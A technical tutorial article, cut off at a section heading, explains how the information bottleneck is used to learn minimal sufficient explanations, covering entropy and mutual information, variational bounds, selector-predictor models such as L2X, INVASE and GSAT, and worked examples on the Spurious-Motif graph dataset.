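# Learning minimal sufficient explanations with the information bottleneck

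## What a minimal sufficient explanation is

A minimal sufficient explanation of a prediction is a part of the input that carries all the information the input has about the label, and as little else as possible. It might be a patch of pixels in a photograph, a few sentences of a film review or a handful of chemical bonds in a molecule. Some machine-learning models first pick out such a part and then predict the label from it alone, and their makers offer the part as the explanation. *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) introduced the objective behind many of these models, which rewards information about the label and penalizes information retained about the input.

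### Accuracy for the wrong reason

A classifier learns whatever predicts the label in its training examples. Cows in photographs mostly stand on grass, so a network that detects grass does well at finding cows. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes how such a network fails to recognize a cow at the beach.

The Waterbirds dataset can be used to measure this problem. Its makers pasted waterbirds and landbirds onto pictures of water or land, and the background matches the type of bird in 4,555 of the 4,795 training images. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, trained a standard image network on this set and measured 93.6% accuracy overall, but 74.9% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. When they removed the 240 mismatched training images, accuracy fell to 68.4% overall and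 33.4% in the worst combination. They also tested large general-purpose models without training them on the task. Qwen3-VL, told to ignore the background, reached 70.6% in its worst combination, while CLIP, which matches images to captions, reached only 31.5%. But CLIP's overall accuracy was only 60.0% on a two-way choice, so the background may not be the only cause of its errors.

A spurious pattern is a part of the input that correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it, so the correlation may not hold in other data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) lists other names for much the same thing, including shortcuts and "Clever Hans behaviour". Whether a pattern counts as spurious depends partly on what people want from the classifier. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) points out that the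 Waterbirds dataset is built on the assumption that the background is irrelevant to the kind of bird, and a birdwatcher might well disagree. Once people have decided that the background is spurious, an explanation should separate it from what determines the label, which a single accuracy figure cannot do.

### Information in bits

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a label Y whose values y have probabilities p(y),

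H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a label with three equally likely values log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, and a label that never varies 0. Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, after one has seen the input X:

H(Y|X) = −Σ p(x) Σ p(y|x) log₂ p(y|x),

where the outer sum runs over inputs and the inner one over labels. The difference between the two is the mutual information,

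I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))],

the average number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. It is symmetric, so Y says as much about X as X about Y, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. It also has a conditional version: I(X;Y|S) = H(Y|S) − H(Y|X,S) is what X adds about Y for someone who already has S.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes a:

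KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) log₂ [P(a) / Q(a)].

The KL divergence KL(P‖Q) is the average number of extra bits needed to encode outcomes from P with a code designed for Q. It is never negative, and it is zero only when P and Q are equal. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the average over inputs x of KL(p(y|x)‖p(y)), which measures how far observing x moves the label's distribution from p(y).

### Sufficient and minimal

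Processing an input cannot create information about its label. Whatever S one computes from X, I(S;Y) is at most I(X;Y), a rule known as the data processing inequality. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, call S sufficient when it reaches this ceiling:

I(S;Y) = I(X;Y).

An equivalent condition is I(X;Y|S) = 0, meaning that the rest of the input adds no information about Y once S is known. *Learning Robust Representations via Multi-View Information Bottleneck* (2020) proves the equivalence using the chain rule for information. Because S is derived from X alone, it adds no information about Y once X is known, so the chain rule gives I(X;Y|S) = I(X;Y) − I(S;Y). This difference is zero exactly when I(S;Y) = I(X;Y).

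The whole input is always sufficient, so an explanation S must also be minimal. A sufficient S is minimal when I(S;X), the information it keeps about the input, is as small as it can be for any sufficient S. Statisticians have an older definition, in which a sufficient statistic (a function of the data) is minimal if one can compute it from every other sufficient statistic. *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck* (2020) proves that the two definitions agree as long as S is a deterministic function of X.

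The rule that maps each input x to its label probabilities p(y|x) is always a minimal sufficient statistic for predicting Y, but such a statistic rarely compresses much. If no two photographs give exactly the same probabilities, the rule merges no inputs, and any shorter representation must lose a little information about Y. *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) says that minimal sufficient statistics exist only for very special distributions, which is too strong if taken literally, and presents the information bottleneck as a way to approximate them.

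Mutual information is an average over inputs, but an explanation is usually about a single input. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) therefore defines the goal for each input separately, as the smallest set of features that gives the label the same probabilities as the full input does. When sufficiency is exact, this makes little difference, because I(X;Y|S) = 0 means the probabilities agree for every input that can occur. When sufficiency is only approximate, the difference matters, because a selection can lose almost no information on average and still leave out the decisive evidence in some rare kind of input.

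### The information bottleneck

Rate distortion theory, the standard approach to lossy compression, starts with a distortion function, which measures how bad each kind of error is, and looks for the fewest bits that keep the average distortion under a limit. But choosing the distortion function already determines which features matter, and for speech nobody knows the right one. To address this gap, Tishby and his co-authors proposed using a second variable to determine what is relevant. If that variable is the transcript, most of the sound wave can be discarded, because the transcript's entropy is orders of magnitude lower. A different part of the same recording becomes relevant if the variable is the speaker's identity.

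Writing X̃ for the compressed version of X, they minimised

I(X̃;X) − β I(X̃;Y).

At β = 0 the best compression sends every input to the same codeword, and as β grows without limit it keeps ever finer detail. They also derived the form of the solution. The probability of assigning input x to codeword x̃ is proportional to

p(x̃) · exp(−β KL(p(y|x)‖p(y|x̃))).

The information bottleneck therefore encodes inputs with the same label probabilities in the same way, however different they look. The KL divergence serves as the distortion function, and it follows from the objective, so no one has to choose it separately.

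Work on explanations often attaches β to the other term. Miao, Liu and Li (2022), in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, for instance, in effect maximise

I(S;Y) − β I(S;X),

where β is the price of each bit kept from the input. This β corresponds to one divided by the original β, so advice to "raise β" has opposite meanings in the two literatures. The price convention applies from here on. I(S;Y) is the prediction term and I(S;X) the compression term. For realistic inputs neither is computable directly, and training replaces both with bounds.

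What β does becomes clearer when one splits the compression term. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, use the identity I(S;X) = I(S;Y) + I(S;X|Y) and call the last part superfluous: it is what S reveals about the input beyond the label. Substituting it turns the objective into

(1 − β) I(S;Y) − β I(S;X|Y).

At β = 0, the objective does not penalize superfluous bits. At β = 1, information about the label brings no net gain, and above 1 the best choice is to keep no information. Useful values of β lie between 0 and 1, where a higher value discards more weak evidence about the label to make the explanation shorter.

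Compression may also help prediction. Kawaguchi and colleagues proved an upper bound on the gap between a network's training error and its error on new data. The bound grows with the superfluous information and with how much the network has absorbed of its training set. They add that the gap can also be closed without compression. The bound assumes that new data come from the same distribution as the training data, so it gives no guarantee about the cow at the beach.

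A result of Achille and Soatto has a similar limit, though it seems more relevant. They define a nuisance as anything that affects the input and is independent of the label, such as the position of an object in the frame. For a sufficient S, they show that I(S;N), the information S keeps about a nuisance N, is at most I(S;X) − I(X;Y). Removing surplus information from S therefore restricts what it can keep about nuisances. Grass is not a nuisance in this sense, because it is informative about cows in the training photographs, so excluding it requires a different argument.

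### A part of the input, not a code

The original information bottleneck does not require the compressed version to resemble the input. If the input fully determines the label Y, then the label itself, used as a codeword, is a perfect solution, because it contains all the information about Y and nothing else. But it is worthless as an explanation, since it only repeats the prediction. There is also no single best code to inspect because, as Achille and Soatto note, any one-to-one recoding of a good code is equally good.

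*An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction* (Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) turns the bottleneck into a method of explanation by restricting the learned code to selections from the input. Without this restriction, the code is typically a vector of numbers that people cannot read. A mask m holds a 1 or a 0 for each sentence of a document X, and the selected part is S = m ⊙ X, the document with the sentences marked 0 blanked out. A person can read S and judge whether it supports the label.

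Restricting explanations to parts of the input increases the number of bits they contain. A sentence like "I walked out after an hour" carries more information about a review than the label "negative" does, so the best selection is minimal only among selections. There may also be more than one best selection. If two sentences each determine the label, either is sufficient, and an explanation that shows the first doesn't reveal the second.

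"Minimal" also refers to the number of bits, not the number of elements. In *Learning to Explain*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) fixed the number of features at k and looked for the k features with the most information about the output. Miao and colleagues argue that a fixed size suits molecules badly. The chemical groups that make a molecule insoluble range from a single chlorine atom to a ten-carbon cluster, and one molecule can have several of them in different places. Penalizing each bit lets the size of the explanation vary from input to input.

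All this assumes that the mask acts on the input itself, but many image models mask internal features instead. In *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested what those features contain. They trained linear classifiers to recognise attributes of one part of an object from the features of another, for example attributes of a bird's head from features at its wing. With features from DINOv3, a large pretrained vision network, the wrong part did almost as well as the right one. Real correlations between head and wing could explain some of this, so they compared the result with a two-stage network that masks the image before computing features, which prevents leakage by design. The gap between the right and wrong parts was then much larger. When a feature-level mask highlights only the wing, the features it keeps may therefore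 contain information about the whole bird.

### Selector and predictor

Models that explain by selection have two components, usually both neural networks: a selector, which takes the whole input and selects which elements to keep, and a predictor, which receives only those elements and outputs a label. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) traces this design to work on text by Lei and colleagues in 2016. In *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* (2024), the selector outputs a probability of keeping each word, random sampling turns these probabilities into a mask of zeros and ones, and training adjusts both networks to make the kept words as informative as possible about the label. Other papers call the selector an extractor, explainer or generator.

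An explanation of this sort is built in, because the model must produce it before it can predict. This is one reason to consider it faithful, meaning that it shows what the model used, since the predictor sees nothing else. Faithfulness isn't guaranteed, however, because the selector sees the whole input. A post hoc explanation describes a model that has already been trained, without changing it. Chen and colleagues' method is post hoc and trains a separate selector to find the features most informative about the given model's output. Their Y is therefore that output, not the true label.

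Post hoc and built-in methods can rightly give different explanations. If a trained model recognises cows by grass, a faithful post hoc explanation should highlight the grass, while a built-in method that aims to find what determines the label should highlight the cow. Miao and colleagues argue for training the selector and predictor together, because a predictor trained on whole inputs may handle fragments badly, which would make its output on a fragment a poor guide to how informative the fragment is. This is a fair objection to post hoc methods when the goal is to learn about the data. It is less useful for explaining why a model already in use made a particular decision, since joint training produces a different model.

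### Motifs and backgrounds

Much of the evidence about these methods comes from graphs. A graph is a set of nodes with edges between some of them, like the atoms and bonds of a molecule. A graph neural network gives each node a vector and updates it several times using the node's own vector and those of its neighbours. It then sums or averages the node vectors into one vector for the whole graph and uses that to predict the label. A selector for graphs typically keeps some edges and drops the rest, so S is a subgraph. In a molecule, S might be the –OH group that makes the molecule dissolve in water. Papers on graphs write G for the input and G_S for the selected part.

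Artificial graphs are useful because their makers know the right answer. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022) built a dataset of 18,000 such graphs, called Spurious-Motif, in *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks*. Researchers still use the design, for example in *TopInG* (2025) and *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection* (2026). Each graph joins a small pattern, the motif, to a background, the base. The motif is a Cycle, a House or a Crane, and it alone determines the label. The base is a Tree, a Ladder or a Wheel. Tree matches Cycle, Ladder matches House, and Wheel matches Crane. In the training data, the three motifs are equally common, and each appears with its matching base with probability b and with each of the other two bases with probability (1 − b)/2. In the test data, motifs and bases are paired at random.

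Take b = 0.9, and treat a graph as nothing more than its motif and its background. The three labels are equally likely, so H(Y) = log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The motif removes all of that uncertainty and therefore carries 1.58 bits about the label. A background removes only some. After one sees a Ladder, the label is House with probability 0.9 and each of the others with probability 0.05, which leaves

H(Y|background) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 2 × 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.57 bits.

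The background therefore carries 1.58 − 0.57 ≈ 1.02 bits (1.016 before rounding). The entropy of the whole graph is the motif's entropy plus the uncertainty that remains about the background once the motif is known, which is 1.58 + 0.57 ≈ 2.15 bits.

| Selected part S | Bits about the label, I(S;Y) | Bits about the input, I(S;X) | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | No |
| Background | 1.02 | 1.58 | No |
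| Motif | 1.58 | 1.58 | Yes, and minimal |
| Whole graph | 1.58 | 2.15 | Yes, but not minimal |

Of these four choices, the motif scores highest under the bottleneck objective for any penalty weight strictly between 0 and 1. But a classifier can also do well in training by looking only at the base and guessing its matching motif. This guess is right 90% of the time in training and a third of the time on the test data. Wu and colleagues argue that this shortcut is much easier for a network to learn than the true rule.

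The example also shows why comprehensiveness, a common criterion that some researchers require in addition to sufficiency, should be used with care. An explanation is comprehensive if nobody can infer the label from what it leaves out. The motif is the correct explanation here, but it fails this test because the discarded background still predicts the label nine times in ten. On data with a spurious pattern, requiring comprehensiveness forces the explanation to include the background.

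The margin between motif and background depends on the 10% of graphs in which they disagree. At b = 1, the background would also carry 1.58 bits about the label, with the same compression penalty, and no information quantity computed from the training data could distinguish it from the motif. Roder and Schweighofer's training set without the 240 mismatched birds is an example.

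## How the objective is made trainable

The bits in the motif example were easy to calculate because the example reduced each graph to one of nine combinations of motif and background, with known probabilities. Real inputs are harder. To calculate I(S;Y), one needs p(y|s), the true label probabilities given a selected part s, and these depend on every input that could have produced s:

p(y|s) = Σ p(y|x) P(s|x) p(x) / P(s), with P(s) = Σ P(s|x) p(x),

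where both sums run over all possible inputs x. The selector supplies P(s|x), its probability of picking s from x. But nobody knows the probability p(x) of each possible photograph, and there are far too many photographs to sum over. The compression term has the same problem, because it depends on P(s), how often the selector picks s across all inputs.

In *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (2016), Alemi, Fischer and colleagues name two cases in which the objective is easier to compute: when the variables are discrete, such as words to be clustered, and when they are jointly Gaussian. For other data, they replace each unknown distribution with one that a computer can evaluate and prove that the result bounds the true objective. Their compressed version of the input was a vector of numbers, but the derivation also works when the compressed version consists of selected parts of the input,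 and Miao and colleagues apply it to subgraphs.

### A lower bound on the prediction term

By definition,

I(S;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|S) = H(Y) + E[log₂ p(Y|S)],

where E denotes the average over inputs, labels and selections. The predictor outputs its own label probabilities, f(y|s). Adding and subtracting log₂ f(Y|S) gives

I(S;Y) = H(Y) + E[log₂ f(Y|S)] + E[log₂ (p(Y|S) / f(Y|S))].

The last term is the average, over selected parts s, of KL(p(y|s)‖f(y|s)). A KL divergence is never negative, so dropping the term leaves a lower bound:

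I(S;Y) ≥ H(Y) − E[−log₂ f(Y|S)].

The quantity E[−log₂ f(Y|S)] is the cross-entropy, the standard training loss for classifiers. H(Y) does not depend on either network, so ordinary classifier training raises the bound on the prediction term, I(S;Y), by lowering the cross-entropy. The bound is below I(S;Y) by exactly the KL term, the predictor gap. This gap is zero only if the predictor outputs the true label probabilities for every part the selector picks.

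### An upper bound on the compression term

The compression term compares the selector's choice for one input with its choices across all inputs:

I(S;X) = E[log₂ (P(S|X) / P(S))].

Alemi and his co-authors replaced the unknown P(s) with a distribution Q(s), called the prior, which they chose before training. The effect of the replacement is

E[log₂ (P(S|X) / Q(S))] = E[log₂ (P(S|X) / P(S))] + E[log₂ (P(S) / Q(S))]
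= I(S;X) + KL(P(S)‖Q(S)).

The left-hand side is the average over inputs of KL(P(S|X)‖Q(S)), which a computer can evaluate, so

I(S;X) ≤ E[KL(P(S|X)‖Q(S))].

The bound exceeds I(S;X) by KL(P(S)‖Q(S)), the prior gap, which is zero only if the prior matches how often the selector picks each part overall. For random edges, the bound has a simple formula in the keep probability p and the prior keep rate r. For text, Paranjape and colleagues choose a prior that sets the expected share of sentences to keep.

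Training therefore minimises

L = E[−log₂ f(Y|S)] + β E[KL(P(S|X)‖Q(S))],

and the two derivations together show what L measures:

L = H(Y) − [I(S;Y) − β I(S;X)] + predictor gap + β × prior gap.

A low L guarantees a high value of the true objective if the averages are taken over the true distribution. In practice they are taken over a training set, and a network that has memorised its training labels can reach a lower loss on that set than on new data.

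The prior gap may be large. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Alemi and colleagues used a standard Gaussian prior and got their best results when the upper bound was around 10 to 100 bits. Telling ten digits apart takes at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. The rest may be real detail about the handwriting or prior gap, and the bound alone cannot separate the two. Fischer later reported better results with a variant that does not fix the prior to a standard Gaussian, and *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (2020) suggests that this flexibility could be the reason.

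### When the trained loss ranks two parts wrongly

The gaps matter because they vary between selections. Suppose the predictor is perfect on the Spurious-Motif graphs, again with b = 0.9. Someone who expects large explanations chooses a prior that favours the backgrounds, which are larger than the motifs, giving each of the three backgrounds probability 0.3 and each of the three motifs probability 1/30. A selector that always picks the motif makes no random choice, so the KL divergence for each graph is −log₂(1/30) ≈ 4.91 bits. For a selector that always picks the background, it is −log₂ 0.3 ≈ 1.74 bits.

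| Selected part | Cross-entropy | True I(S;X) | Upper bound on I(S;X) | True objective, β = 0.5 (higher is better) | Trained loss L, β = 0.5 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif | 0 | 1.58 | 4.91 | 0.79 | 2.45 |
| Background | 0.57 | 1.58 | 1.74 | 0.22 | 1.44 |

The trained loss ranks the background above the motif, which reverses the order under the true objective. This error comes from the prior, so more data would not help. Lowering β below about 0.18 would make the trained loss rank the motif first as well.

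The predictor gap can cause the same mistake. Suppose the prior is uniform over the six parts, so that each carries the same penalty of log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits, and the predictor has learned to recognise backgrounds but not yet motifs. Given a motif, it assigns each label a probability of one third, so its cross-entropy is 1.58 bits, compared with 0.57 bits for a background. Training then pushes the selector towards backgrounds. Further training could close the gap, but only if the selector keeps passing motifs to the predictor. This seems a realistic danger if, as Wu and colleagues argue, backgrounds are much easier to learn.

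### Other ways to keep the selection small

L2X, the fixed-k method from *Learning to Explain*, uses only the lower bound, with no compression term and no prior. In principle, each subset of k features needs its own predictor, but Chen and colleagues used a single network for all of them and set the unselected features to zero. When they kept ten words of each film review and blanked out the rest, the classifier they were explaining made the same prediction as before for over 90% of reviews. For images of the digits 3 and 8, keeping four of 49 patches preserved the prediction 95.8% of the time.

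*Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that L2X's objective measures mutual information only when the trained predictor outputs the true p(y|s), that is, when the predictor gap is zero. *Explainability as statistical inference* (2022) justifies the same objective without this condition, by showing that it is a lower bound on the likelihood of the original model's outputs under a model that predicts them from selected features.

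Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar (2019), in *INVASE*, let the number of features vary from input to input. As *Toward Causal-Aware RL* (2022) explains, their method looks for the selection that minimises

E[KL(p(y|X)‖p(y|S))] + λ E[|S|],

where |S| is the number of selected features, also known as the L0 norm of the mask, and λ is the price of each one. The first term equals I(X;Y) − I(S;Y), the amount by which S falls short of sufficiency. INVASE therefore has the same prediction term as the information bottleneck but prices elements instead of bits.

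*Is Interpretable Machine Learning Effective at Feature Selection for Neural Learning-to-Rank?* (2024) describes INVASE's penalty as the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values) of the selector's output. The descriptions are compatible, since the keep probabilities add up to the expected number of selected features. An L1 penalty on a network's weights is different, and *Feature Selection using Stochastic Gates* reports that training with one by gradient descent performs poorly and does not remove features from the input layer.

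A third approach keeps the compression term but estimates it directly, without a prior. Yang, Schmatz and colleagues (2026), in *SMILE*, a method for medical diagnosis, use an encoder to turn each input and each selected part into a short vector. For a batch of N examples with vectors z₁ to z_N, they calculate a matrix of similarities,

K_ij = exp(−‖z_i − z_j‖² / 2σ²),

and divide it by the sum of its diagonal, which gives a matrix A whose eigenvalues λ_i add up to 1. They then treat the eigenvalues like probabilities and calculate a Rényi entropy, a generalisation of the usual entropy with an adjustable order α:

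H_α(A) = log₂(Σ λ_i^α) / (1 − α).

If all N vectors are identical, one eigenvalue is 1 and the rest are 0, so the entropy is 0. If the vectors are all far apart, every eigenvalue is close to 1/N and the entropy is close to log₂ N. The same calculation gives the entropy of the inputs and the joint entropy of the inputs and selected parts. The estimated mutual information is the sum of the two separate entropies minus the joint entropy.

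This removes the prior gap but introduces other errors. The estimate depends on the similarity width σ and on the batch size, because the entropy estimated from a batch of 64 examples cannot exceed 6 bits. The estimate also assumes that the encoder loses no information. If the encoder discards detail, the data processing inequality implies that the mutual information between the encoded vectors is at most I(S;X), so the penalty can miss information that a reader sees in the explanation. Yang and colleagues call the assumption "over-optimistic".

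Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, compared a bound with a direct estimator in models that first predict named concepts, such as a bird's wing colour, and then predict the label from those concepts. On bird photographs, the bound gave higher label accuracy for four of seven model types and the estimator for three. On animal photographs, the estimator gave higher accuracy for five of the seven, with one tie. The differences were at most 1.1 percentage points on both datasets, so the results only weakly support the paper's claim that the estimator's tighter control improves performance.

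### Counting bits and counting elements

Penalizing the amount of information selected and penalizing the number of elements can lead to different selections when some elements carry many more bits than others. Suppose the outcome of a loan application can be determined from either a postcode with 1,024 equally likely values or three independent yes/no answers, each equally likely to be yes or no. The postcode is one element carrying 10 bits, while the answers are three elements carrying 3 bits in total. A penalty on the number of elements therefore favors the postcode, while a penalty on bits favors the answers.

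Two selections of the same size can contain different amounts of information. Yang et al. give an example with two pairs of features, each of which separates two classes equally well. The values of one pair are widely scattered, and those of the other form tight clusters. A limit of two features allows either pair, but a penalty on information favours the clustered pair because its entropy is lower. In practice, the method combines a cap of k elements with the compression term.

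A penalty on information doesn't discourage repetition. If every document in a collection repeats its title in the page header, keeping both copies carries no more bits than keeping one. An explanation that keeps both is longer than it needs to be, and only a size penalty would shorten it. A fixed k also makes the explanation too long when one word is enough, because the selector still has to fill the remaining places.

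These contrasts apply to I(S;X), but the upper bound used in training may not preserve them. Miao et al.'s bound for random edges depends on the probability of keeping each edge, not on what the edge contains, so an edge with detailed attributes adds as much to the bound as a plain one kept with the same probability.

### Gradients through a discrete choice

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts each parameter according to how a small change in it would affect the loss. A sampled mask of zeros and ones blocks this because it gives no useful gradient. If the selector raises a sentence's keep probability from 0.70 to 0.71, the sentence's mask value usually stays the same and occasionally jumps from 0 to 1.

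INVASE solves this by trial and error. It samples a mask, compares the predictor's loss on the selected features with the loss of a baseline network that sees every feature, and uses the difference to make good selections more likely. This method needs no gradient from the predictor, but each sampled mask gives a noisy signal. Chen and his co-authors chose the Gumbel-softmax trick because it tends to have lower variance than estimators based on sampled rewards.

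The trick moves the randomness outside the selector. To choose one of d elements with probabilities p₁ to p_d, one first draws a random number u_i between 0 and 1 for each element and converts it into Gumbel noise, G_i = −ln(−ln u_i). The element with the largest value of ln p_i + G_i is then an exact random draw from the probabilities. Finally, one replaces this hard choice with soft weights,

C_i = exp((ln p_i + G_i)/τ) / Σ exp((ln p_j + G_j)/τ),

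where the sum runs over all elements j and τ is a temperature. With the noise held fixed, the weights change smoothly with the probabilities, so gradients can pass from the predictor back to the selector.

Suppose a selector gives two sentences probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the random numbers are 0.2 and 0.6. The noise is then about −0.48 and 0.67, and the totals are −0.83 and −0.53, so the less likely sentence has the higher total in this draw. At τ = 1, its weight is only 0.57. At τ = 0.1, the temperature Chen's team used, its weight is 0.95 and the other sentence's is 0.05. Lower temperatures bring the mask closer to an all-or-nothing choice, but the weights then barely respond to small changes except near a tie.

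To pick k features, L2X makes k such draws and takes the largest weight each feature receives. Two draws may pick the same feature, so the mask can contain fewer than k features. For graphs, Miao and his co-authors apply the trick to a separate keep-or-drop choice for each edge.

A soft mask also weakens the claim that the predictor receives only the selected part. A rejected sentence with a weight of 0.05 still reaches the predictor during training, and the network can amplify it. After training, L2X keeps the k features with the highest scores and drops the rest, so the explanation may leave out something the predictor learned to use.

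### Information a predictor can use

Shannon's mutual information assumes a predictor that can extract any pattern from S, however complicated. Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of two independent coin flips comes up heads. The two flips together carry 1 bit about the label, but a linear classifier that receives them as separate inputs can do no better than guess. A one-to-one recoding can also make an easy problem very hard without changing the mutual information.

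*Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck*, by Dubois, Kiela and colleagues, proposes to count only the information that a chosen family of predictors V can use. V might contain all linear classifiers, or all networks of a given design. The usable information about the label, called V-information, is

I_V(S→Y) = H(Y) − min E[−log₂ f(Y|S)],

where the minimum is over all predictors f in V. If V contains every possible predictor, this equals I(S;Y). Otherwise it can be lower, as with the two coin flips.

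This is the lower bound from cross-entropy training, evaluated at the best predictor in V. Dubois and colleagues consider it the correct criterion, not merely an estimate of I(S;Y). They attribute the predictor gap to a failure of training only to the extent that the current predictor falls short of the best one in V. The rest of the gap, between that best predictor and an ideal one, is information that nobody using V could have exploited.

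That is convincing when the aim is good predictions or an account of what one particular model can use, but less so when the aim is to learn what determines the label. If no predictor in V can recognise the Crane motif, the background of a Spurious-Motif graph may well have more usable information than the motif, and the criterion would favour the background.

The decodable bottleneck also replaces the compression term. Dubois and his co-authors take training examples that share a label, give them arbitrary new labels, and measure how well predictors in V can recover these from the compressed version. The less V can distinguish one cow photograph from another, the less it can memorise. The selector or encoder is trained to make this recovery fail while the predictors are trained to make it succeed, which can make optimisation unstable. But the objective is easier to estimate from limited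 data than Shannon information, with guarantees that depend on how complex V is. Across 562 trained networks, they found that this kind of minimality correlated strongly with performance on new data.

They also proved that if the input determines the label and the compressed version is ideal in both respects, then every predictor in V with the lowest possible training loss also achieves the best possible test loss. A selection can only approximate this ideal, because the pixels of two cows differ even after the selector has removed the grass. Like the bound of Kawaguchi and colleagues, the theorem covers only test examples from the same distribution as the training examples.

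## How randomness in attention blocks information

Graph Stochastic Attention (GSAT), introduced by Miao and colleagues, trains a selector and a predictor with the loss L derived above, and gets its compression term from noise. Attention weights are numbers that a network computes to control how strongly each part of its input affects the output. GSAT treats these weights as probabilities, so during training each edge of a graph reaches the predictor only some of the time. The selector can make an edge more reliable, but doing so adds a penalty to the loss.

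### From a graph to an explanation

The selector runs a graph neural network over the whole graph. For each edge, it joins the vectors of the two end nodes and feeds them to a small network that ends in the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The output, which lies between 0 and 1, is the edge's keep probability p. A Bernoulli draw, or biased coin flip, then keeps the edge with probability p and drops it otherwise. Given the graph, the draws for different edges are independent. The predictor then computes label probabilities from the sampled graph. It uses the same graph neural network as the selector, and only the last layers differ.

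After training, the edges with the highest p are presented as the explanation. GSAT sets no size limit during training, but showing a subgraph still requires a cut-off. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) describes the two usual choices, a threshold on the scores or a fixed number of top edges. The pictures in the GSAT paper avoid a cut-off by shading each edge according to its p, rescaled so that the lowest value in the graph becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. A graph with probabilities from 0.70 to 0.75 therefore looks as clear-cut as one with probabilities from 0.05 to 1.

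For molecules and large graphs, Miao and colleagues randomly keep or drop nodes instead of edges, and they keep an edge only if both its end nodes are kept. If two neighbouring atoms each have a keep probability of 0.7, the bond between them has a 49% chance of being kept.

In practice the draws are softer than coin flips, because GSAT uses the Gumbel-softmax trick to obtain gradients. For a single keep-or-drop choice, the trick gives an edge the weight

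w = σ((ln(p/(1 − p)) + ln(u/(1 − u)))/τ),

where u is a random number between 0 and 1, and GSAT sets the temperature τ to 1. With p = 0.7, a draw of u = 0.2 gives a weight of 0.37 and u = 0.6 gives 0.78. Rounding these weights to 0 or 1 would reproduce the coin flip exactly. Since rounding can only lose information, the soft weights reveal at least as much about p as the coin flips do, and a compression term calculated for coin flips may understate what reaches the predictor in training.

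### What certainty costs

The bound on the compression term compares the selector's draws with a prior Q. GSAT's prior ignores the graph's real edges and joins every pair of nodes with the same probability r, the prior keep rate. For one graph, the KL divergence is then

Σ [p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r))] + constant,

where the sum runs over the graph's edges. The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits. The default r is 0.7, with 0.5 on two datasets. Training starts at r = 0.9 and lowers it by 0.1 every ten epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data) until it reaches the chosen value.

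| Keep probability p | Cost at r = 0.9 (nats) | Cost at r = 0.7 (nats) | Cost at r = 0.5 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.30 | 1.20 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.69 |

At the default setting, the compression term for an edge is zero at p = 0.7, about 0.36 nats if the selector always keeps the edge, and about 1.20 nats if the selector always drops it. The term therefore pulls irrelevant edges towards 0.7 rather than 0. The explanation is the set of edges whose randomness the selector removes despite this penalty.

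This comes from the prior, not from the information bottleneck itself. If half the graphs in a dataset contain a certain edge, its presence carries 1 bit of information. A selector that always drops the edge reveals 0 bits, and one that keeps it 70% of the time reveals about 0.49 bits. Always dropping the edge minimises the true compression term, whereas keeping it 70% of the time minimises the term used in training. Miao and colleagues chose a high r because it often gave more robust explanations than values near 0, which push towards sparse graphs.

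GSAT sets the weight β to one divided by the number of edges, so the penalty is an average over edges. Keeping every edge with certainty gives a penalty of 0.36 nats at r = 0.7, whatever the graph's size. That is about a third of the cross-entropy from guessing among three equally likely labels (1.10 nats), so the pressure to compress is fairly mild.

One can also work out where each p settles. Hold the predictor and the other keep probabilities fixed, and let b be the average cross-entropy when the edge is absent minus the average when it is present. With true coin flips, the average cross-entropy falls along a straight line as p rises, with slope −b. Setting the derivative of the whole loss to zero gives

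p = σ(ln(r/(1 − r)) + b/β).

In a graph with 50 edges, β is 0.02. An edge that doesn't affect the cross-entropy keeps its p of 0.70. One that lowers the cross-entropy by 0.02 nats settles at 0.86, and one that lowers it by 0.06 nats settles at 0.98. An edge that raises it by 0.02 nats drops to 0.46. Ranking edges by p therefore ranks them by how much each one helps prediction on the training data, given that the others are present most of the time. An edge in a spurious pattern can also help prediction, and Miao and colleagues rely on a separate theorem, with its own assumptions, to rule this out.

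According to *How Interpretable Are Interpretable Graph Neural Networks?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2024), GSAT's released code uses unnormalised attention values where the formula has p. Chen, Bian and colleagues, a different group from the Chen and colleagues who created L2X, used the correct form in their own experiments and found that the two versions performed about equally well.

### Why weights without noise limit nothing

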